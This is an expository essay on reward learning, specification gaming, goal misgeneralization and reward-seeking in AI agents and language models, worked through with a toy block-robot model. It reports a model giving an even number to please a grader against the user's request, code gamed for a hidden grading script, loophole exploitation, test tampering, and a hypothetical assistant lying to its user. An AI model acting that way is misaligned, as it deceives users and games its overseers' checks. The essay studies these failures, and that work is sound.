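# Why Optimizing a Coded Reward Does Not Make an AI Want to Follow Instructions

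## Rewards, instructions and what it means to follow one

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program tries something, the result is scored, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers have used the method for robot control, board games and dialogue systems, and AI companies now use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of these systems also take requests in ordinary language. A system that scores well at a task will often do that task when somebody asks for it. But the score and the request reach the system by different routes and at different times, so a system can score very well even if its behavior depends little on the request.

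### A robot with two blocks

The thing that learns is the *agent*. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, observes the new state, and carries on until the attempt ends. One such attempt is an *episode*. The agent chooses its actions by a rule, the *policy*, which nowadays is usually a neural network. In symbols the policy is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step a reward function outputs a number, the *reward*, and the *return* adds up the rewards, counting later ones for less. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, give the return as

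$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Now put a robot arm in front of a table with a red block and a blue block on it. A person asks for one of them, and the arm has to drop that block in a tray. When the episode ends, a script works out the reward:

```
wanted = "red" if "red" in instruction else "blue"
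reward = 1 if block_in_tray == wanted else 0
```

A *programmatic reward* is a training score computed by written code. It can come from a video game's score or a unit test, which is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right output. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that delivers the right block on step 20 earns a return of about 0.83, and one that takes until step 40 earns about 0.68. Faster delivery therefore earns a higher return, although the person giving the instruction never mentioned speed.

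The script uses the instruction to decide which block counts. The policy also receives the instruction as an input, alongside the camera image, which makes it a *language-conditioned policy*, $\pi(a \mid s, \text{instruction})$. The designer has to build both connections. If the policy doesn't receive the instruction, and people ask for red and blue equally often, the robot can only guess and will be right half the time. If the script doesn't use the instruction, so that any block in the tray earns the point, the robot can't learn anything from the instruction about what will score.

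### What the agent reads, and what it never sees

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes the order of events in ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent acts through a batch of episodes, the reward function scores them, and an update rule then changes the network's parameters so that the better actions become more likely next time. The acting network never receives the score. The essay compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from the ones that do, which eventually produces a dog that sits on command even though no dog was ever given a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since training typically adjusts a single network rather than selecting among a hundred, but it gets the timing right. One commenter fairly points out that a designer can feed reward values to the network as an input, though common methods don't.

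The block robot's policy receives the sentence "bring me the red block" before the arm moves, while the training program receives the reward of 1 or 0 after the block lands in the tray. This difference matters more once training ends, because the reward script stops running but people keep talking to the robot. How the robot responds to the word "red" in somebody's kitchen depends on how training changed the network.

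Whether the person speaks or types changes very little here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, allows a message to contain text, images or audio, all of which become tokens (the small units that a model processes) before they enter the model. Speech adds chances to mishear, but a robot that hears "red" correctly can still ignore it.

### Understanding, letter and spirit

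A robot that ignores the word "red" in a request may or may not have understood it, and the two cases need different fixes. *Understanding* a request means being able to tell what the speaker wants, for instance by answering a question about it correctly. Complying with the *letter* of a request means doing what the words literally require, while complying with the *spirit* means doing what the speaker evidently wants.

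Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested both whether language models understood a request and whether they complied with it. They told the models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with the user. Then the user asked for "some" of them. The researchers counted giving several as compliance, giving none as non-compliance, and giving exactly one as exploiting a loophole, since one ring is arguably "some". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash also exploited the loophole, and both models tended to give a single object even when they had 10,000. Yet when asked in a separate multiple-choice question whether the user wanted one object or more than one, both models answered correctly every time.

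This result doesn't show a general tendency to exploit loopholes, because the researchers' prompt gave the models a reason to keep what they had, and several other models in the study gave away more than one. The models that gave away only one arguably served the spirit of their first instruction at the expense of the user's. Still, they had identified what the user wanted and did something else that fit the literal wording of the request, so better comprehension wouldn't have helped the user.

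AI companies ask their models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. OpenAI's document on model behavior has a section under that heading, which directs the model to weigh intent and context along with the wording. Elsewhere, the document gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It also warns against doing more than the user asked. An assistant helping someone through a difficult situation with a peer may suggest what to say, but must not message the peer on its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's corresponding document, asks the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a person who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from.

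The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also distinguishes an agent that does what I instruct from one that does what I intend, and uses King Midas as a cautionary example. Closing what the paper calls the "instruction-intention gap" might require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. The paper adds that people's intentions can themselves be misinformed or harmful, so good behavior requires more than obedience. OpenAI addresses this by ranking instructions. Under its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should put the letter and spirit of higher-ranked instructions first, so a model that refuses to help build a bomb is following an instruction that outranks the user's, unlike a robot that brings the blue block because blue was closer.

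The two-line script checks only whether the arm did what the instruction literally says, so an arm that knocks a coffee cup off the table on its way to the red block still gets its point.

### A behavioral meaning for "wanting"

An agent could understand its instructions and follow both their letter and their spirit in every training episode, then stop doing so once training ends. What it is disposed to do when no one is scoring it is therefore a separate question.

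Here, an agent "wants to follow instructions" to the extent that it follows them even when a different action would earn more reward, and when there is no reward at all. This definition describes an observable pattern of choices, so it can apply to a robot arm and requires no view about consciousness.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares a model that acts on what its developer intends with a model that acts on what its *grader* (whatever assigns the score) rewards. While the developer and grader agree, the two models produce identical outputs, so observing them can't tell them apart. Only cases where the developer and grader disagree are informative, because the first model then follows the developer and the second follows the grader.

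The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, give a simple example in a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A user asks for a random odd number, but an apparently stray block of metadata in the same prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model, a late training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4. A poor understanding of the word "odd" can't explain that answer. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this behavior occurs.

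An acting network that never sees its reward can still act to satisfy the grader, because it can form beliefs about what the grader rewards. A language model has read a great deal about how people train and test language models, and it can find clues in its surroundings. In another hand-picked transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model put an unrelated string-parsing pattern into its code because a hidden grading script in its working environment checked for that pattern. Choosing behavior according to what one believes the grader rewards is called *reward-seeking*.

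Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, relative to a particular range of inputs, because an agent may side with the user in ordinary chat and with the grader on tasks that resemble its training. Their test also doesn't identify why a model seeks reward. A model might value a grader's approval for its own sake, or might seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both kinds of model would behave the same way while a grader is around, and the definition deliberately includes both.

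### Three ways for the robot to fail

Suppose the block robot scored 1 in nearly every training episode, but now someone asks for the blue block and gets the red one. This could have at least three quite different explanations.

The code may have rewarded the wrong thing. The first line of the script checks whether the letters r-e-d occur anywhere in the instruction. They occur in "Bring me the blue block, not the red one" and in "I'm tired, just bring me the blue one." In both cases the script gives the point for red, and the better the robot learns, the more reliably it will bring red. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from a training run in which a robotic arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. According to a reply to *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong,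 the exact rule was a fixed bonus for grasping the red brick with its bottom face more than 3 cm up. Flipping the brick over was easier than stacking it, so the agent flipped it. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" (others say *reward hacking*) to mean satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They blame the specification, since the learning algorithm worked as it should.

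Alternatively, the agent may never have needed the instruction. Suppose the script is fixed so that it always gives the point for the right block, but whoever set the table always put the requested block nearest the arm. Then taking the nearest block scores 1 every time, and the agent can ignore the instruction. If the requested block were nearest in only 90% of episodes, taking the nearest block would still score 0.9 on average, and reading the instruction would add only 0.1. *Instruction neglect* means acting on some other cue like this because the cue was enough in training.

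It belongs to a wider class, *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. DeepMind (2022) stresses that this can happen even when the specification is correct. In its example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, the agent could earn reward by following an expert that visited them in that order, so it learned to follow, which works only when the one it follows takes the correct order.

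An agent may also comply only because compliance earned reward. Suppose a robot understands the instruction and brings the right block wherever the blocks are placed, but only when a small lamp over the table is lit, which happens whenever the scoring script is running. When the lamp is off, the arm does whatever training happened to leave it doing, since no episode with the lamp off ever affected its parameters. A language model can behave the same way without a lamp if it has a belief about the grader, as in the odd-number example.

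Reward-seeking could reasonably be seen as instruction neglect with the grader as the cue, and Højmark and colleagues present it as one more case of a model tracking a proxy. The two are still worth separating because they respond differently to changes in training. Shuffling the blocks breaks the nearest-block habit, because the habit then scores 0 in some episodes. No comparable change works as easily against an agent that correctly anticipates its grader, because the grader's verdict is the score in every training episode. Adding more varied episodes may leave that agent scoring just as well as an obedient one.

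This robot is simple enough that we can test for each failure. We first run the script by hand on the request that went wrong. If it gives the point for the red block, the reward was at fault. If it doesn't, we swap the blocks and repeat the request. If the arm goes to the same position as before, it was not using the words. If the arm passes that test, we repeat the request with the lamp off to see whether its behavior depends on the lamp. The evidence on larger systems can be grouped by the same three failures, but less cleanly, because a language model can have all three at once and nobody can identify what plays the role of the lamp.

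## How a reward changes an agent, and why its goal stays open

Swapping the blocks reveals when a robot has learned to take whichever one is nearest, but to explain how such a robot can score 1 in every training episode and still end up ignoring the instruction, we need the rule by which training changes the network. That rule is short enough to work through by hand.

### The update rule

Treat the robot's task as a single choice, red or blue, and write $\theta$ for the parameters of its policy. If action $a$ earns reward $r(a)$, the expected reward in situation $s$ is

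$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a)$$

Training should move $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient of $J$. The gradient of $\log \pi$ equals the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This is an average over the actions that the policy itself takes, so the training program doesn't need to try them all. It can let the robot act once and use the result as a rough estimate of the whole sum:

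$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a small positive number that the designer picks. This is the basic *policy-gradient update*.

The last factor is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives how much the log-probability of the action just taken would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The reward multiplies every entry by the same number, so it sets how far the parameters move, and a negative reward reverses their direction. The network and its inputs at the time determine everything else about the direction. A robot that brings the red block because of the word "red" and one that brings it because it was close both score 1, so the reward contains no information about why the action was good.

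In longer tasks the signal is even less specific, because the return from a 20-step delivery can multiply the gradients for all 20 steps, including steps that made no difference to the outcome. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trained the agents in most of the experiments below, adds a *critic*, a network that estimates how much return to expect, so that an update depends on whether the action led to a higher return than estimated. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. Both changes make learning steadier, but neither adds information about why an action was rewarded.

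### Two cues and one reward

Give the robot just two inputs. The instruction is $x_1$, which is +1 when the person names red and −1 when the person names blue. Nearness is $x_2$, which is +2 when red is nearer and −2 when blue is. The 2 stands for a cue that is more prominent in the robot's input than the instruction, as a block's position in a camera image might well be. The robot takes red with log-odds

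$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad P(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both weights start at zero, so at first it guesses.

For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability is $(1-P(\text{red}))\,(x_1, x_2)$ when the robot takes red and $-P(\text{red})\,(x_1, x_2)$ when it takes blue. In training, the block the person names is always the nearer one, so the inputs are either $(1, 2)$ or $(-1, -2)$. If the person names red and the robot takes it, the reward is 1 and the weights move by $\alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot (1, 2)$. If the person names blue and the robot takes blue, the two minus signs cancel and the weights move by the same amount in the same direction. A wrong choice earns 0 and leaves the weights unchanged. After any number of episodes, the weights are therefore $(k, 2k)$ for some positive $k$.

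When both cues favor red, the log-odds of taking red are $k + 4k = 5k$, so at $k = 1$ the robot takes the right block 99.3% of the time. If the instruction names red but blue is nearer, the inputs are $(1, -2)$ and the log-odds are $k - 4k = -3k$, so at $k = 1$ the robot takes red less than 5% of the time. Further training makes this worse. At $k = 2$ the training score is above 99.99%, but the robot takes the named block in only about one in 400 cases where the cues conflict.

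The outcome depends on the size of the nearness input, which was 2. If nearness had entered as ±0.5, the weights would have grown as $k$ and $0.5k$, the log-odds in the conflict would have been $k - 0.25k = 0.75k$, and the robot would have obeyed. In general, if nearness enters as $\pm c$, the log-odds in the conflict are $k(1 - c^2)$, and the robot obeys only if $c$ is below 1. Changing $c$ does not change the script, the instructions or the scores on offer.

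Training cases in which the cues conflict would fix this. With inputs of $(1, -2)$, taking red earns the point and adds a multiple of $(1, -2)$ to the weights, so the instruction's weight $w_1$ rises and nearness's weight $w_2$ falls. If half of all cases conflict, the changes to $w_2$ cancel on average and only $w_1$ grows.

If only one case in ten conflicts, the first updates raise $w_2$ 1.6 times as fast as $w_1$, so the robot initially gets worse at conflicts. It eventually recovers, because cases it nearly always gets right produce almost no further change. But it learns from a conflict only when it happens to take the right block, which by then it seldom does. If only one case in a hundred conflicts, ignoring the instruction lowers the average score by just 0.01, so whoever is running the training might reasonably stop while the robot still ignores it.

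### CoinRun

The classic demonstration of this in a real network used CoinRun, a platform video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids monsters and pits, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the only reward was 10 points for collecting it. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

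What the agent had learned could be described as "go right" or as "go to the wall at the end," so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the same rewards had produced two different wrong goals in one system, moving right in the agent's behavior and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

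Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moves right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%. The difference could well come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than from any attempt to reach the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues then used a proprietary algorithm to construct two candidate reward functions, using unlabeled images from 50 of the altered levels. Both candidates fitted the original training data. A person looked at one picture for each and chose the one about the coin. This choice supplied one bit of information that 200 million steps of correct reward had not. After further training on the chosen candidate, with no new reward from the game, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

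A few conflicting levels can supply that information too. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The share needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share in three maze games. Where cheese usually lay in a corner, the agent learned to head for the corner until about 10% of levels put the cheese elsewhere. Where it usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. They also prove a general version of the one-in-a-hundred problem. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training may stop once the average return is within some margin of the best possible. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can then pass if the share of conflicting levels is no larger than that margin.

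One remedy is to choose levels by *regret*, the gap between what the agent earned on a level and the most it could have earned. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese has moved, so the training program keeps choosing those levels. When the program had exact figures for the best possible return, the most flexible version of the method worked at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past attempts, results were less reliable, and in one game the method did worse than picking levels at random. The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels and some way of producing them. A maze designer can produce them by moving the cheese, but it's much less clear how to list every cue that happens to accompany a person's requests.

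### What breaks the tie

CoinRun is one example of a general problem. Two goals that call for the same behavior in every training situation earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of functions: two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and which one training reaches depends on the network's *inductive biases* (its built-in tendency to learn some patterns sooner than others) and on chance, such as the random starting values.

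*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a theorem. It assumes a training method that might output any agent whose behavior is optimal in the training situations. If a substantially different goal has the same optimal behavior in those situations, the method may output an agent that pursues that goal elsewhere, even if the feedback during training was perfect.

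They are mainly concerned with honest answers, and their example is an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Every label in training is right, so the AI might learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict. The two differ only later, on bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. In the same way, "do what the person asked" and "do what the checker will accept" can match throughout training and differ later, on mistakes the checker misses.

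The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It applies to training methods that have no bias among equally capable agents, and real methods do have biases. The block robot's training had one too, since whether $c$ was above or below 1 determined the result every time. So whether training produces the right goal depends on the learner's biases, which people have only begun to measure.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object such as a red cross in small mazes. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. The agents then chose between pairs of other objects. Nothing in training specified which to choose, yet their choices were consistent enough that a simple ranking of objects correctly predicted the preferred one in about 90% of unseen pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices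 more than color did.

They then expanded the set to 298 agents and modeled each one's preferences with only ten numbers, $w$. The value of an object with features $\phi$ is $\phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how salient the features are to the network. In this model, training on a goal object only ever moves $w$ along $S^T\phi$, the direction that the goal's own features set. The block robot works the same way with

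$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal of $SS^T$ then gives the two cues relative strengths of 1 and 4, matching the earlier $k$ and $4k$. Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

This does not amount to a general rule such as "networks go by shape". Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test, training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offering it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by color rather than shape, even though both groups used convolutional networks (a standard type for images) and PPO. Brown and Young's model can accommodate this difference because $S$ has separate entries for each feature. But somebody has to estimate those entries for each kind of network, and a conversation is much more complex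 than a maze with ten features.

### Does reward training produce an agent that wants reward?

The block robot finishes training with a weight on the instruction and a larger one on nearness. It has no weight on reward, because reward was never an input. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner makes a general argument from this kind of observation. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He expects that reinforcement learning generally won't produce such agents. He thinks designers should treat reward as a tool for strengthening some of a network's computations and ask which ones it will strengthen, rather than read the reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is.

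Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever led to the trash going in, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later becomes clever enough to work out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but nothing in its history has strengthened choices made for the button's sake. And if it cares about trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would turn it into a robot that cares about something else.

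Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get high reward, but points out that it selects just as strongly for everything that always goes along with reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a red goal, and nothing else around is red. Training then equally favors an agent that heads for red things and one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce creatures that mainly pursue it.

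One of Shah and colleagues' experiments supports Turner. In DeepMind's sphere-visiting task, the agent's inputs included its most recent reward, so it had the information a reward optimizer would have used. But when the researchers paired it with a partner that took the wrong route, it kept following the partner despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Still, this was a fairly simple agent in a simulated obstacle course, and the disagreement with Turner is mostly about cleverer agents.

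Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He expects training to favor policies that choose whatever they expect to earn reward, because in a system that understands the world well, these will tend to outscore policies that try to complete the task. A policy that tries to complete the task can score as well only if the reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the human will rate highest.

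The block robot's original script gave the point for red if the request contained the word "tired". So when someone says they are tired and asks for the blue block, a robot that predicts the script earns a point and a robot that obeys the person earns nothing. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up giving the evaluator's answer instead of its own honest one. But "fully capable" here means optimal for the training score in every situation, and Turner denies that real training produces such agents. The proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the best policy assume thorough exploration. In Turner's example, an agent that never tries a rewarding drug on the other side of the world never gets the update that would make it an addict. Steven Byrnes, another commenter,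 suggested that if reward and task completion coincide in the early examples, the agent might come to want either or both, and an agent that wants to complete the task might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

Neither side had much evidence about language models. Turner's essay covers policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and he says he hadn't analyzed agents that start out as pretrained language models. In a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he argues that the cheating seen in recent models is specification gaming, meaning that the models do what a faulty score rewarded, which is different from choosing actions because they lead to reward. A commenter on LessWrong replied that recent models do seem to want to "solve the task", where tampering with the tests counts as solving it, and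 that this is closer to wanting reward than to wanting what people intend.

Turner's later essay also says that there was no experimental data on models that pursue reward without tampering with it, but some now exists. In OpenAI's odd-number example, the o3 snapshot that returned 4 gave up the task to satisfy a grader. That is the choice in Turner's definition, though a single transcript can't show that the model makes it "reliably". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also reports early signs of motivations like reward-seeking. It warns against focusing on reward in particular, because several similar motives are about as plausible or more so. We would expect this if reward can't distinguish between goals that earn it equally.

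Turner seems right about the mechanism, and his argument is enough to show that training a model on reward doesn't imply that the model wants reward. It doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely in a model that has read about graders and can predict them. It also gives no reason to expect the model to follow instructions, since an agent that cares about nearness is no more obedient than one that cares about points.

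### Understanding a wish without caring about it

In the two-cue example, $x_1$ is correct in every case, including the conflicts, so a readout attached to it would always give the right answer to "Which block does the person want?" By the previous section's definition, the robot understands the request. It takes the blue block anyway because the weight on the other cue is larger. A better language system wouldn't help, since $x_1$ has no errors to fix.

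Writers on AI risk have long pointed out that a machine could know what its makers want and have no inclination to do it. In the same way, a biologist can understand that natural selection shaped the human sex drive to produce offspring, and still use contraception.

Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an AI personal assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always meets her friends in restaurants, so "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" earn the same approval. When the pandemic arrives, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant knows she wants one, but it reminds her how much she has been missing the curry. When she says she'd rather not get sick, it tells her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. Its knowledge of Alice makes things worse here, because it uses that knowledge to persuade her to eat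 out.

This story is invented, so it shows that the combination is coherent but not how often it happens. Choi and colleagues' gold-ring experiment is a mild real case. Models that could say what the user wanted gave something else, although the prompt had supplied a competing aim.

### The case for optimism about language models

The agents discussed so far started with zero weights or random network parameters. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text in which people ask for things and other people do them, so it plausibly has an internal representation of doing what was asked before it receives any reward. Training then only needs to select that pattern, and a small update might be enough.

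The two-cue robot gives a feel for how much this could matter. Start it with weights of $(3, 0)$, so that it already leans strongly toward the instruction. It gets 95% of training cases right before the first update. As before, the named block is always nearer, so training adds $k$ and $2k$ to the weights. In a conflict the log-odds of obeying are now

$$(3 + k) - 4k = 3 - 3k$$

and the robot obeys more often than not as long as $k$ stays below 1.

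It takes a lot of training to reach that point, because a robot that is nearly always right gets very small updates. By the time $k = 1$, its training score has risen from 95% to 99.97%, which takes on average about 19 times as many updates as the untrained robot needed to reach 99.3%. So a robot that starts out obedient stays obedient if it is trained only briefly, even though its training data contain no conflicts. If training toward a perfect score continues long enough, the robot still stops following the instruction when there is a conflict.

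Brown and Young's results with maze agents are consistent with this account. The agents kept valuing features of their first goal after a second training stage that never rewarded those features. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value the shared feature more, and they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. If language models work similarly, a model that already tends to do as people ask would be slower to learn a replacement goal. The analogy is loose, though, because the first stage in the mazes was itself reward training and the agents had only a handful of features to choose from.

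Even so, a pretrained model can represent a request and still act on something else. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten worked examples in which it had to request the values of two unknowns and then evaluate an expression. The prompt told it to give the answer once it had all the values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" Every example had contained a question, and Gopher followed that pattern instead of the written instruction. Gopher is now very old, and no reward training was involved, so this is weak evidence about how often current models do the same.

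The more serious difficulty is that people also write about exams, loopholes and pleasing the boss. A model that has learned "do what was asked" from text has very likely learned "do what will get good marks" too, and a small amount of reward training might select that pattern just as easily. While the two patterns lead to the same actions, the model's existing tendencies determine which one the reward strengthens. Whenever the grader rewards something the user didn't ask for, each update that follows a rewarded action makes the model slightly more likely to ignore the user. An initial tendency to follow instructions only affects how long this change takes.

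## Agents trained by coded rewards or demonstrations to carry out commands

An agent's starting tendencies and the commands and scenes it trains on all affect whether it learns to use instructions. Researchers trained agents on commands for years before today's language models existed. They found ways to make a network depend on words, but also found that a network can score very well without depending on them.

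### Command, action, check, update

Language-conditioned reinforcement learning repeats four steps. A program picks a command and sets up a scene in which the agent could carry it out. The policy receives the command and its observations, and acts until the episode ends. Code then checks whether the agent carried out the command and outputs a reward. Finally, the training program updates the network.

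Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) built an early agent of this kind at DeepMind, described in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*. The agent started in a room, equally far from two objects, and received a word that described only one of them, such as the name of a shape or color, or "striped". Walking to the correct object earned a reward of 1, and walking to the other earned −1. The episode ended if the agent had chosen neither after 300 steps. The program chose the objects at random and the words at random from a set of 59.

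This agent learned nothing from reward alone, even over millions of episodes. It started with almost no knowledge of images or language, and a single number at the end of an episode gave it very little information about either. The researchers therefore trained the same network on extra tasks, such as predicting the next image or guessing the instruction's words from the current view. The agent then learned the words, and it could correctly combine a familiar color and shape that it had never seen together in training.

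In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) gave agents in the video game Doom commands such as "Go to the green torch", using 70 commands in all. Each episode had one correct object and four wrong ones. The agent got a positive reward for reaching the correct object and a negative reward for reaching any other. "Go to the red object" might mean a keycard in one episode and a torch in the next, so the agent couldn't tie each command to one target. In the hardest setting, where the agent and the objects all started in random places, the best agent succeeded in 83% of episodes with familiar commands and 73% of episodes with 15 commands that the researchers had kept out of training.

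That agent used the command to set a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each of its visual features, so a word like "green" could keep some features and suppress others. A second agent received the same rewards but took the words and the image side by side as inputs. It reached the right object 24% of the time, barely better than picking one of the five at random. So even with a correct reward and varied episodes, whether the words had any effect depended heavily on how the network combined them with the image.

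### The checker must interpret every command

The check in these experiments is easy, because the program that places the objects already stores which one is correct. It is still manageable in *BabyAI*, a grid world that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built to study how agents learn language. Its language contains $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ possible commands, and a single program can check whether any of them has been carried out.

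The program can check whether the agent carried out a command because a short list of grammar rules generates every command. The agent can go to an object, pick it up, open it or put it next to another one. The objects are doors, balls, boxes and keys in six colors. Each rule has a fixed meaning, so the program can split a command into parts and check each one. For example, going to any red door satisfies "go to a red door", and a command with two parts joined by "and" requires the agent to do both, in either order.

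Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, say that coding a reward for following instructions requires, in general, "a full interpreter of the instruction language". The code has to determine whether each possible command has been carried out, for every state in which the agent may leave the world. Their example is "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and face any direction, and stray blue blocks make no difference. A programmer could write a check for this shape with some effort, but it wouldn't help with checking other shapes.

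Programmers who code a reward for following commands must decide what even simple words mean, such as whether a block in the top right corner of a grid is "above" one in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "above" would mean immediately above in their reward code. An agent trained on that code learns the programmer's sense of "above", which may not be what the person giving the command has in mind.

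A checker for the command "tidy the kitchen, but leave out anything I might still need" would have to work out what counts as tidy and what the speaker might need, which is most of what we wanted the agent to learn. Writing such a checker for all requests would require already having solved language understanding. This is one reason most research in this area used artificial sentences generated from simple templates, as Luketina and colleagues found in their survey. Bahdanau and colleagues responded to this problem by learning the reward from examples, an approach the next section covers.

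Another way around the problem is to compute the reward without using the prompt's wording. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) do this with current robot models in *Prompt Driven Exploration*. Each task has its own checking code and a standard prompt. The training program picks a task, gives the policy a prompt, assigns a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and updates the network with PPO. If the task is "open the drawer", a robot that opens the drawer gets a reward of 1 whether its prompt was "open the drawer" or "pull the handle toward you".

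At first, the robot failed every time it was told to close the microwave. It grasped a mug instead, apparently because it had trained on a similar-looking task in which a mug went into the microwave. Another AI model viewed the failures and suggested new prompts, and the same network shut the door when given "push on the microwave door until it shuts". The researchers then rewarded these successes and trained the network to take the same actions under the standard prompt, reaching near-perfect success in training. A prompt with bad grammar or an odd meaning was just as useful if the door ended up closed. The reward had strengthened a connection between some words and an outcome, and no part of the code that checked for success represented what the words meant.

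### How little a policy can lose by ignoring the command

The two-cue robot showed that a network can come to rely on the wrong cue when two cues always agree. A short piece of information theory gives the general limit on how much a command can matter in training. Write $v$ for what the robot sees, $\ell$ for the command and $a$ for the action. The *entropy*

$$H(\ell \mid v) = -\sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid v)\log_2 p(\ell \mid v)$$

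averaged over scenes, measures in bits how uncertain you would be about the command if you could see only the scene. It is 0 if the scene gives the command away and 1 if two commands are equally likely. The *conditional mutual information* $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ measures how much the command and the action reveal about each other once you know the scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derive a limit from the fact that entropy is never negative. Rearranged, it reads

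$$H(\ell \mid v) - I(\ell; a \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v, a) \ge 0$$

So the information that the command adds about the action can't exceed the uncertainty about the command that remains after seeing the scene.

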